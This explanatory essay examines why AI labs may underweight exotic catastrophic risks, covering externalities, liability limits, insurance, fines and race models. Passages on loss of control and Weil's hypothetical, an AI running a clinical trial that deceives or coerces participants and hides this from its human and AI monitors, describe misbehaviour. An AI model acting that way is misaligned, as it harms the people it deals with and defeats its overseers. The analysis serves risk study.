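# Why AI labs might underweight exotic catastrophic risks relative to ordinary commercial incentives

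## What the claim says and how underweighting is measured

Frontier labs are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They face the same commercial incentives as any other firm: revenue, market share, investors' expectations, costs, lawsuits and reputation. Unlike most firms, some of them are led by people who believe their product could greatly raise living standards but could also end in catastrophe. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, counts the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the experts who hold this view. Critics argue that labs tend to put ordinary business ahead of these concerns, and therefore spend too little on preventing a catastrophe or move too fast for the danger they themselves describe.

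Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, warned in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competitive pressure could lead AI companies to underinvest in safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues more specifically that labs neglect catastrophic risks. It sums up their approach as "we'll deal with it when we get there" and treats the neglect as a market failure. In this debate, underweighting a risk means giving it less weight in decisions than some benchmark requires, and much of the disagreement is about that benchmark.

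### Exotic, familiar and everyday risks

An exotic catastrophic risk is a possible disaster that would be very severe but has never happened, so nobody can estimate its probability from past frequencies. Plane crashes are also rare, but they are familiar because airlines fly often enough to produce a record of accidents, which insurers can use to set prices and engineers can use to learn what fails.

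No such record exists for exotic risks, and a period without disaster is only weak evidence of how likely one is. Suppose the hazard, meaning the rate at which a disaster occurs given that it has not yet happened, is 0.2% a year. Thirty years would then pass without a catastrophe about 94% of the time. If the hazard were 0.1%, the figure would be about 97%. Thirty years without a catastrophe would therefore hardly help anyone tell the two hazards apart.

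Loss of control of an AI system is the standard example of an exotic catastrophic risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research synthesis that over 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, defines it as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require AI systems able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives them the access to do harm. A chatbot that threatens a user doesn't meet the definition if its developer can still switch it off. Some experts find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential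 risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. These estimates are judgments rather than frequencies calculated from past events.

AI could also help someone who wants to make a novel pathogen but lacks the skill. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used a biological foundation model, an AI model trained on biological data, to generate a heavily modified virus from scratch. That virus infects bacteria, not people, but some models can also design pathogens more harmful than their natural equivalents. Past pandemics give some idea of how much damage a new disease could do, but not of how often someone with AI assistance would try to release one, or succeed. Testing directly whether AI helps people make dangerous pathogens could break treaties or national security law, so researchers often measure how much it helps with harmless substitute tasks,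 such as growing low-risk bacteria.

The legal threshold is much lower. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, the property damage must arise from a single incident. A lab could therefore take great care to prevent catastrophes as the law defines them and still neglect the exotic ones, which might have millions of victims.

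With everyday AI harms, by contrast, such as a service outage or an offensive chatbot reply, customers notice within hours and the company loses money or reputation. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models errors of this kind and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Its example is competing travel agencies that use a chatbot, which might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. In the model, competition generally leads such firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. The company that supplies the underlying AI may still invest too little, because it collects only part of the value its safety work creates. A lab's good record on offensive output is weak evidence of how it handles exotic risks, because those risks lack the quick feedback that produces such a record.

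### Why market incentives may fall short

An externality is a cost that falls on people other than those who chose the activity causing it. Askell and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars over a possible brake fault. A buyer who fears bad brakes can choose another make, but a pedestrian in front of the car has no purchase to withhold and so can't influence the manufacturer through the market.

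Bengio and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. They argue that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many of the possible harms from AI fall on third parties. Competition makes this worse, because a developer that holds back a model for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one. Liability law may not correct this, because responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and a victim may be unable to connect an injury to any particular design choice. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but evidence on how well these work in the long run is limited.

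This account fits some exotic catastrophes better than others. Its example is sexual imagery made without the subject's consent, which already occurs and harms victims one at a time. The harm from a loss of control would not be diffuse and might not be hard to trace. The harm from a pathogen might well be hard to trace if investigators could not establish which model its maker had consulted. In both cases, third parties would bear most of the loss. Bengio and colleagues also point out that in mature safety-critical industries a system must often meet a numerical standard of reliability, whereas computer scientists cannot yet offer comparable assurances about AI. A regulator who wanted to correct the market would therefore be unable to rely on such a standard, as regulators usually do.

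Some commercial incentives favour safety. Askell and colleagues note that customers pay more for systems they can trust, accidents damage reputations, and lawsuits and fines are expensive. Employees and investors also care how their products affect others. Drug companies, too, gain from reaching the market early, but they have not generally raced to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have made those companies bear much of the cost of failure. So these pressures can change the size of the externality. A catastrophe large enough to destroy the lab and its customers is also not wholly an externality, because the lab would bear part of the harm.

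### Too little by which benchmark

A lab's spending can be too little for its own good, for the good of the labs together, or for the good of society. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, defines the labs' joint interest through a single limit that binds every competing developer and is set to maximize their total payoff. He notes that this differs from the best outcome for society because the labs' total payoff leaves out the benefits to customers and the losses to everyone else.

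An example with invented numbers illustrates the three benchmarks. A precaution would cut the yearly chance of catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%. A catastrophe would cost society $20 trillion and wipe out three labs worth $1 trillion each, whichever lab caused it. The precaution lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by one in a thousand, so its yearly value is a thousandth of whatever loss the decision-maker counts.

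| Whose loss counts | Size of the loss | Value of the precaution per year | Worth $2 billion a year? | Worth $5 billion a year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lab | $1 trillion | $1 billion | No | No |
| The three labs together | $3 trillion | $3 billion | Yes | No |
| Society | $20 trillion | $20 billion | Yes | Yes |

If the precaution costs $2 billion, a lab that has to pay alone will refuse, because the precaution is worth only $1 billion to it. All three labs would gain by splitting the bill, since each would pay about $670 million. At $5 billion, even a united industry would refuse, and only society would want the money spent. "Underweighting" covers both refusals, but an agreement among the labs would fix only the first. In both cases the lab is acting in its own interest. It cannot lose more than it is worth, whatever damages a court might award, so it leaves the other $19 trillion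 out of its calculation.

Nobody knows the true figures, though economists have tried to estimate them for society as a whole. Jones starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly output per head. How much society should spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In his model, the optimal ratio of spending on prevention to consumption is the product of three numbers: the effectiveness of spending (the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by one percent), the risk itself, and the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption. With cautious values of 0.01, 1% and 180, the product is 1.8%. His full model, with its baseline assumptions, gives 15.8% of GDP a year, without counting future generations.

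That result varies widely across Jones's 10 million simulations. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that the best amount to spend averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP, but was zero in about a third of the simulations because the risk was negligible or the spending achieved nothing. Jones settles on at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, which he considers far above present spending. This is a sum for a whole country, so we can't infer from it what share a lab should pay, let alone what would serve the lab's own interest.

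*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a larger figure by assuming that spending can guarantee a good outcome. It estimates that even if the risk is only around 1%, a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption each year for that guarantee, and concludes that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But no known safety programme offers such a guarantee, so the 10% is better read as a price for complete success than as a recommended budget.

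A fair benchmark must also include the harm done by delay. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. If advanced AI could save people who will die without it, then even a high probability of catastrophe may often be worth accepting from the standpoint of those now alive. He leaves aside the standpoint on which reducing the risk to humanity as a whole matters most, and in an accompanying post he cautions that a verdict on the best timing would need to consider other factors. Still, speed alone doesn't show that a lab is underweighting the danger, because the lab may instead be putting a high value on the benefits.

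A simpler measure is a target for the safety share, the fraction of a lab's research resources that goes to safety work. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, and that a group of researchers in 2024 called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Outsiders could in principle check whether a lab meets such targets. A lab that misses its own target has broken a promise, but whether it has devoted too little to safety by any of the three benchmarks depends on what the missing work would have achieved.

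### Four routes to underweighting

The simplest reason a lab might underweight a catastrophic risk is that the loss would fall on others, as in the example. A lab that refuses to pay $2 billion for a $1 billion benefit to itself has calculated correctly, so better information would not change its decision.

A lab that delays may also lose business to rivals. Suppose the precaution costs only $500 million, which a lab would gladly pay, but holds up its next model and so sends $1 billion of business to competitors. The precaution now costs the lab $1.5 billion in total, so it declines. The three labs together would still gain $3 billion for $500 million, because the $1 billion only moves from one of them to the others. Race models, in which developers gain by arriving first and choose how much safety to give up for speed, formalize this reasoning. Jones, in his interview with Gilson, calls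 the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma and adds that each lab can tell itself that the race will go on whatever it does, and that it may be safer than the others.

Decision-makers may misjudge the probability. If a lab's managers think the precaution cuts the chance from 0.02% to 0.01%, they will value it at $100 million and reject it at $500 million, which harms their own shareholders. Askell and colleagues think overconfidence is a particular danger here because neural networks are hard to interpret and their failures are hard to foresee. Managers who overestimate the chance tenfold would instead value the same precaution at $10 billion and spend too much.

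Finally, an organization may fail to act on what some of its people know. Its engineers may estimate the risk correctly, but the people who set the release date may never hear the estimate, or may have stopped listening after many earlier warnings came to nothing. The company may then behave as if it were selfish and ignorant, even if as a whole it is neither. Askell and colleagues mention poor corporate governance as a cause of bad decisions about risk.

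The right remedy depends on the cause of the underweighting. Making labs pay for harm to outsiders does little to change the decisions of a manager who sincerely believes the chance of harm is zero. A rule that applies to every lab removes the competitive penalty for delay, but it will be too lax if everyone who writes it underestimates the risk.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these routes. Legal and economic theory can establish how large a gap well-informed, self-interested labs would leave, given assumptions about the stakes. Experiments can test how people treat rare losses and respond to a rival, though only with small sums. Statistics from other industries can show whether familiar kinds of accidents are more common under financial or competitive pressure. Accident investigations can establish who knew of a danger beforehand and where the warning stopped. A lab's finances, ownership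 and budget can indicate how strong the pressure is and how much money goes to safety. Its decisions when safety would take time or reduce revenue are a more direct test of the weight it gives to risk, because they required a choice. Testimony can show what people inside believed and why they acted, provided one allows for the witnesses' own interests.

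## Liability, insurance and customers: what preventing a catastrophe is worth to a company

The prospect of paying damages for harm it causes gives a company a reason to take care, but it can't pay more than it has. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages a court might award. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) points out that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes him liable for $30,000, because he loses everything either way.

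### Why care stops rising

Suppose a firm with assets A can spend x on care to lower the probability p(x) of an accident that does damage L. Under strict liability, the firm must pay for the damage whether or not it was careless, but it can pay only up to A, so it expects to pay p(x)min(L, A). The efficient amount of care minimizes x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected damage. A firm that maximizes expected profit instead minimizes x + p(x)min(L, A). The two sums are the same as long as L is no larger than A. Beyond that point, a larger L makes more care worthwhile for society, but the firm has no reason to provide it because its expected payment doesn't rise.

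A hypothetical firm illustrates the gap. It has $100 billion in assets and a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each year, and every $100 million a year it spends on precautions halves that chance.

| Damage from a catastrophe | What the firm spends on care per year | Efficient spending per year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $47 million | $47 million |
| $1 trillion | $47 million | $379 million |
| $10 trillion | $47 million | $712 million |

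If a catastrophe would cause $1 trillion in damage, the firm leaves the risk ten times as high as it should be. A firm with less than about $72 billion in assets would spend nothing on prevention, which fits Shavell's finding that injurers with few enough assets take no care.

The cap on losses also encourages firms to take up activities they should avoid. Shavell's example is a utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. The firm in the table counts a yearly cost of $191 million, made up of $47 million for precautions and $144 million in expected payments, so it will go ahead with a product that earns $500 million a year. But if $1 trillion is at stake, the expected damage with those precautions is more than $1.4 billion a year. Even with ideal precautions, the product would cost society $523 million a year, which is more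 than it earns, so nobody should build it unless it also benefits other people.

The problem is milder under a negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it took less care than the law requires. In the $1 trillion case, a firm with $400 billion would take the full $379 million of precautions, because taking fewer would cost it $391 million in precautions and expected damages combined. Under strict liability the same firm would spend only $247 million. But a negligence rule depends on courts knowing what proper care is. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that for AI the rule would require only established safety practices, and so would give labs no reason to look for better ones.

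### How much a lab has to lose

A lab's assets arguably include its future profits, which its owners lose if it goes bankrupt. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric in which the prospect of losing those profits can make a firm more careful than is efficient, provided that lawsuits are the main threat to its survival. If poor profits are the main threat, the firm takes even less care than Shavell's reasoning predicts. According to the article, many AI startups worry more about poor profits, because falling behind a competitor is a more pressing danger to them than having to pay for a disaster.

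In the same article, Cristian Trout uses figures from mid-2025 to assess whether the leading AI companies could survive a sudden bill of $20 billion, which he takes to be about the most that commercial insurers could cover. He considers bankruptcy extremely unlikely for Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, but plausible for many startups. OpenAI and Anthropic might survive by raising more money, if the disaster did not scare off their investors. Trout concludes that judgment-proofness (being unable to pay damages in full) is not the industry's main distortion. He works for a company that insures AI, but he had previously argued the opposite and writes that the result surprised him.

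Yet $20 billion is small compared with the damage an exotic catastrophe could do. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion (Friedman 2025, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*). No AI company could pay for another pandemic. A company's inability to pay full damages may therefore matter little for disasters that insurers could handle, but a great deal for the ones that worry the labs' own leaders.

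The size of a lab's assets hardly matters in the worst disasters. Weil, a law professor, calls such harms "practically non-compensable" in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. If an AI system kills a million people, the award will bankrupt its developer and most of the damages will go unpaid. An even worse disaster might leave no working court to award damages, and human extinction would leave nobody to sue. The lab's staff would die too, but Weil says they would not feel the loss of their own lives as strongly as the loss of eight billion people and all future civilization.

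### Charging for near misses

Since nobody can collect damages after such a catastrophe, Weil wants courts to charge labs for catastrophes that could have happened but didn't. Courts would do this through punitive damages, which they add to the sum that compensates the victim. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from the people and the other AI system that are supposed to monitor it. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, for a total of $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each victim receives a further $20 million in punitive damages.

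The calculation works only if near misses reliably lead to lawsuits. If only one in ten deployments this dangerous led to a lawsuit, the award would have to be $20 billion for labs to pay an average of $2 billion per deployment, and an award that large could bankrupt a startup. Weil acknowledges that his scheme fails if labs can be confident that no near miss will occur, though he sees no strong reason to expect this.

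Labs might also prevent the smaller harms that serve as warnings but leave the risk of catastrophe unchanged. For example, a developer could train its systems never to deceive trial participants without making them any less likely to escape human control. Weil concedes this danger in an online discussion. He would award punitive damages only where the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk. Juries would then have the difficult task of judging both how likely an unprecedented disaster was and what would have prevented it.

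US courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they hesitate to award a large multiple of the victim's actual loss, such as the multiple of 200 in the clinical trial case. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that harms closely related to catastrophic risks may be hard to find and that courts' estimates would vary widely. A lab might then get more for its money from good lawyers than from safety research. Weil answers in the AXRP interview that juries need not be precise. If their errors are as likely to be high as low, a lab will still expect to pay roughly the right amount. He also argues that regulators have to estimate the same risks, and have to do so before any system has failed.

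Even if juries decided every case perfectly, liability would not cover every cause of a catastrophe. Weil imagines that Meta releases a model, Chinese labs learn enough from it to catch up, and OpenAI rushes in response and causes harm. No court would hold Meta liable for that harm, so liability cannot make a lab pay for the pressure it puts on its rivals.

### What insurers cover and what they could cover

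Insurance turns a large, uncertain future loss into a regular bill, and an insurer that can tell careful customers from careless ones will charge the careful ones less. As of late 2025, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, brokers expected AI developers' existing policies to cover most of the harms seen so far, such as false statements by chatbots and copyright violations. But few policies mentioned AI, and insurers had begun to add exclusions for it. Several startups and the established insurers Chubb and Munich Re were selling cover designed for AI, but only for small and medium-sized accidents involving customers.

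Existing insurance policies offered little cover for catastrophes. They almost certainly excluded warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they capped the payment for any single claim. Few labs would want to buy the missing cover voluntarily, for a reason Shavell identified. If someone with $30,000 in assets buys $100,000 of liability cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on his victims. A buyer who isn't risk-averse will refuse, and even a risk-averse one might.

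A government could require labs to buy insurance. Weil suggests requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, so that a lab could deploy a system only if an insurer agreed to cover it or investors agreed to put up the capital instead. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues that this is better than letting labs choose their own safety auditors, because an insurer that misjudges the risk loses its own money.

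Whether compulsory insurance makes anyone safer depends on what the insurer can observe. In Shavell's model, full cover leads to efficient care if the insurer can see how careful the customer is and adjust the premium. If the insurer can't, the customer has nothing to lose and takes no care. A utility with $200 million of its own money at risk might pay for extra inspections, then drop them once it held a $1 billion policy. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, reached a similar conclusion and warned that such requirements can also shut out firms with few assets. An insurer can check whether a lab has locked its server rooms, but would find it much harder to check whether a model has hidden aims, because the lab may not know either.

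Insurers can also become judgment-proof. European rules require them to hold enough capital to survive a year's reasonably foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence, which allows for one failure in 200 years. A catastrophe expected once in 500 years could fall outside that standard, and an insurer that would not survive it has little reason to include its full cost in premiums. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, separately objects that strict liability could make it much more expensive for potential victims to insure against injury, and would harm the people it is meant to protect unless the benefits of safer AI exceeded that added expense.

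### Catastrophe bonds and shared liability

Investors can bear some risks that insurers won't. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, like those that already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would place money in a separate fund, and a lab would pay them a yearly return. If a specified AI disaster occurred, the fund would pay for the damage and the investors would lose their money. Labs that scored better on an independent safety index would pay a lower return.

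Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year. Because nobody can model the risk well, investors would want 10% to 14% a year to bear it. If five labs paid $10 million each, their $50 million would support between $350 million and $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think this could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Reti runs a startup that measures AI risk and would presumably gain from such a market.

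Even the larger sum does little about judgment-proofness, because the biggest AI companies could pay it themselves. They would also be paying five to seven times the expected loss for protection they don't need, so few would buy it unless the law required them to. Any benefit would have to come from the safety index's effect on the price. The bond also needs a clear trigger. A court judgment is accurate but slow, while a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, is quick to confirm but may not indicate a real catastrophe. An AI disaster would also probably send technology shares down just as investors lost their bond money, which makes these bonds less attractive than hurricane bonds.

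Friedman proposes that if one lab caused more damage than it could pay for, the other labs would have to pay the rest, each in proportion to its own riskiness. This would give every lab a financial reason to watch its rivals and share safety techniques with them. The obvious objection is moral hazard, because people take more risks when others will bear part of the cost. Friedman replies that the other labs would pay nothing until the responsible lab had used up all its own money. He adds that a lab that can't pay for the damage it causes already passes the excess cost to the public, and that competitors are better placed than the public to object.

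Friedman's reply deals with moral hazard better than with measurement. He suggests estimating riskiness from computing power, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and revenue from AI products. A lab can lower these only by being smaller, not by being more careful. For a catastrophe on the scale of a pandemic, the industry's combined wealth might not cover the damage.

### The state as insurer, and the nuclear precedent

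Governments already insure against catastrophes in practice, because they can't credibly promise to refuse help afterwards. Trout proposes that they charge labs for this insurance. Each lab would pay a fee for every training run above a certain size, based on the risk estimated in a survey of experts, including the labs' own. To encourage honesty, the government would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that pays respondents more if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. A lab would still want to understate its risks, so the government could ignore that lab's answers when setting its fee.

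No government could pay out after an existential catastrophe either, as Trout admits. The fee could still work, because labs would pay it in advance, like a tax. Its weakness is that the experts' honest opinions can be wrong, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against.

Private insurers in the United States were unwilling to cover a severe nuclear reactor accident in full, and companies were unwilling to build reactors without cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined $60 million of private insurance per reactor with up to $500 million from the federal government, and capped liability at the total. An operator's liability was therefore the same for a $10 billion accident as for a $560 million one.

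The government charged each plant for its share of the cover by multiplying the plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate, so a well-run plant paid as much as a badly run one of the same size. Trout points out that such a fee could influence only the decision about how large a plant to build.

In 1975 Congress added a form of shared liability. If the damage from an accident exceeded the operator's private insurance, all the country's nuclear operators would have to contribute, but only after the accident. By Friedman's reasoning, this should have led them to monitor one another. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, they set up no effective monitoring body until after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a Pennsylvania plant. Four years is a short period to judge from, but the delay suggests that companies have only a weak incentive to act on a charge they may never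 have to pay.

After the accident, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants, and a mutual insurer, which its policyholders own. Operators must belong to the institute to buy a policy from the mutual, and the institute's inspections now affect their premiums. The article describes this as an unusually effective case of industry self-regulation, helped by a federal regulator that can revoke licences. This suggests that a similar arrangement might work for AI labs. But nuclear operators built theirs after an accident that the industry survived, and an exotic catastrophe might not leave AI labs the chance to do the same.

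Weil rejects the Price-Anderson Act as a model for AI. He argues that capping liability is tolerable for nuclear reactors because regulators know how to make them safe by other means. He thinks no set of rules would make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, so he wants labs or their insurers to bear the most extreme losses.

### Fines

A fine can avoid the judgment-proof problem because an authority can impose it for a missing precaution, without waiting for a disaster. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, for example when a large developer breaks its own published safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever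 is higher.

A lab with revenue of $50 billion a year would take in enough to cover the American fines of $1 million and $3 million in under eleven minutes and about half an hour, respectively. The European maximum would be $1.5 billion, or eleven days' revenue. That is close to the $2 billion in Weil's clinical trial example, and it doesn't depend on a near miss. The American fines are too small to change a decision about a major release by themselves, although a violation might also embarrass the company or count against it in a lawsuit.

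### What customers pay for

Customers can reward safety without help from courts or regulators. Tsoy shows how, using a model in which a lab supplies an AI system to several competing businesses. The lab first decides how much safety training to do. Each business then negotiates a fee, adds safety training of its own and decides how much to sell. Accidents cost the businesses money and become rarer as the amount of safety data grows.

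A company with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. The company gains from those sales, but the industry as a whole doesn't, so competition pushes safety investment above the level that would maximize joint profit. If five companies sell moderately similar products and accidents halve whenever the safety data doubles, Tsoy's formulas imply that each company aims for about 50% more safety data than would maximize joint profit. Additional rivals don't necessarily make the products even safer, because they also reduce each company's profits and therefore the return on its investment.

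The lab recovers only part of the value of its safety training through the fees it negotiates. Its business customers would pay for more safety training if they acted together, but each bargains separately. In the economic model, the lab invests more in safety if it charges a flat subscription than if it charges by the amount of text processed, because a subscription lets it keep more of the gain.

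Tsoy's results depend on accidents being frequent enough to affect costs and becoming predictably rarer as training continues. Exotic catastrophes have neither property. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains how that weakens a lab's incentive to prevent them. Inventing facts makes chatbots unreliable, which discourages customers such as banks from using them for important work. Labs have good reason to solve that problem because whichever lab does will win customers. A lab that makes an unprecedented catastrophe less likely can't show customers a comparable improvement, and the benefit may come long after investors expect results.

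Companies have even less incentive to fund exploratory safety research because it costs money upfront and produces mostly ideas, which competitors can copy. The article cites a survey in which about 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research prioritized more. When the examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions, fewer respondents chose "much more", though the overall share wanting more stayed the same. According to the article, this suggests that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. This is indirect evidence at best, since the survey measured opinions rather than spending.

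Some research serves both commercial and safety purposes. Labs have put great effort into reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, because it makes products more useful as well as better behaved. If methods like this also keep much more capable systems under control, customers will have unintentionally paid for a good deal of protection against catastrophe. Many experts doubt these methods will be enough and think labs need new ways of building AI.

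A lab's concern for its reputation probably doesn't fill the gap, because a serious accident would frighten customers away from its competitors too. Three Mile Island damaged the whole American nuclear industry, not just the plant's owner. When the owner sued the manufacturer and embarrassing details about both began to emerge, other nuclear companies pressed them to settle. If AI labs share a reputation in the same way, a lab that pays for extra care protects its competitors' sales as well as its own and receives nothing from them in return.

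## Economic models of competition between labs

Some critics of the externality argument conclude that rational, well-informed developers have no reason to race towards human extinction, since it would kill them too. If labs race anyway, these critics argue, they must be ignorant of what AI will do, and the remedy is to study the danger rather than tax it. Grace (2026) likewise argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast isn't clearly good even for a selfish developer.

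However, people may accept some risk of dying in a disaster if the prize is large enough. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, gives the example of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. Some of its physicists feared that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere or oceans. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to run that risk, but later said he would stop only if the chance was more than about three in a million. The calculations gave a slightly lower figure, and the work went on. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy" and suggests 1% might have been a more realistic estimate.

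Compton was also competing with a German programme. In several mathematical models of AI races, as in his case, a catastrophe ruins the competitors themselves, and each of them fears losing to a rival.

### Why a lab might join a race it would rather nobody ran

Suppose two labs could each build superintelligence. If the first system is safe, the lab that builds it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If it causes a catastrophe, each lab loses 100. The table shows one lab's expected payoff, depending on how likely the first system is to cause a catastrophe.

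| What the labs do | 5% chance of catastrophe | 15% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 0 | 0 |
| This lab races alone | 4.5 | −6.5 |
| Both race | −5 | −15 |
| Only the rival races | −14.5 | −23.5 |

At 5%, the lab does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both labs would be better off if neither raced. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Jones sees in AI development. At 15%, the lab does better by racing only if its rival races too, which makes the game a stag hunt. The game changes from one type to the other at about 9%, where the expected gain from racing alone equals the expected loss.

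*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), an online essay by a philosophy teacher, uses payoffs of this form. It points out that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, have put the danger at 10% or more. If a catastrophe is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, 10% is enough to make the race a stag hunt. An agreement to stop would then need no punishments, because neither side would want to break it. The hard part would be verifying that each side had stopped.

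The argument depends on how much the people in charge want to win. One reader of the essay replied that getting superintelligence quickly could decide whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives more or less indefinitely. A leader who valued winning as highly as he feared catastrophe would face a prisoner's dilemma at any probability of catastrophe below 50%.

Researchers disagree in the same way about races between countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a model in which self-interest could lead two rival countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. A model by RAND, an American research organization, suggests instead that incentives will continue to favour speeding up.

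Even in a stag hunt, labs can end up racing at a loss. In the 15% column, a lab that races alone expects to lose 6.5, so reaching the goal isn't worth the risk. But once its rival is racing, a lab that drops out is worse off, because it still faces the risk of catastrophe and gives up its chance of winning. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds the same pattern in a model of many firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Firms expect to gain from reaching AGI when the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit these firms whether they took part or not, so "they may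 as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the same point about a race between the United States and China. Waiting offers no protection against ruin if ruin is equally likely whoever moves first. This answers the critics' objection only if a lab's withdrawal would barely change the danger. In the example, a lab would prefer to drop out if doing so cut the chance of catastrophe from 15% to below about 5.6%. A lab that causes most of the danger by itself therefore can't use this argument to justify racing, but one of five similar labs might be able to.

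Bueno de Mesquita also concludes that a lab calling for regulation while spending billions on development may sincerely want a rule that binds everyone, because the rule would let it be more careful without falling behind.

### Trading safety for speed

Labs in the example choose only whether to race, but most race models also let them choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

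Every team gets a payoff of 1 if its own system works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's system works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

If nobody knows any team's capability, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to the team, so its expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case lowering its safety makes a disaster more likely by ε, so its expected loss is ε/n. In equilibrium, teams choose the level of safety at which the gain equals the loss, s = μ/(en), or full safety if the formula gives more than 1.

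When the importance of skill relative to cutting corners (μ) and the enmity between teams (e) both equal 1, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution, and the risk with five teams falls to 60%. In this model, the prospect of suffering in a disaster makes teams careful only if they mind losing much less than they mind disaster, there are few of them, or skill matters more than cutting corners.

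Armstrong and his co-authors also found that knowledge can make the race more dangerous. For two teams with e equal to 1 and μ equal to 2, their formulas give no risk if neither team knows any capabilities, a 33% risk if each knows only its own, and a 42% risk if each knows both. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners on safety. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows.

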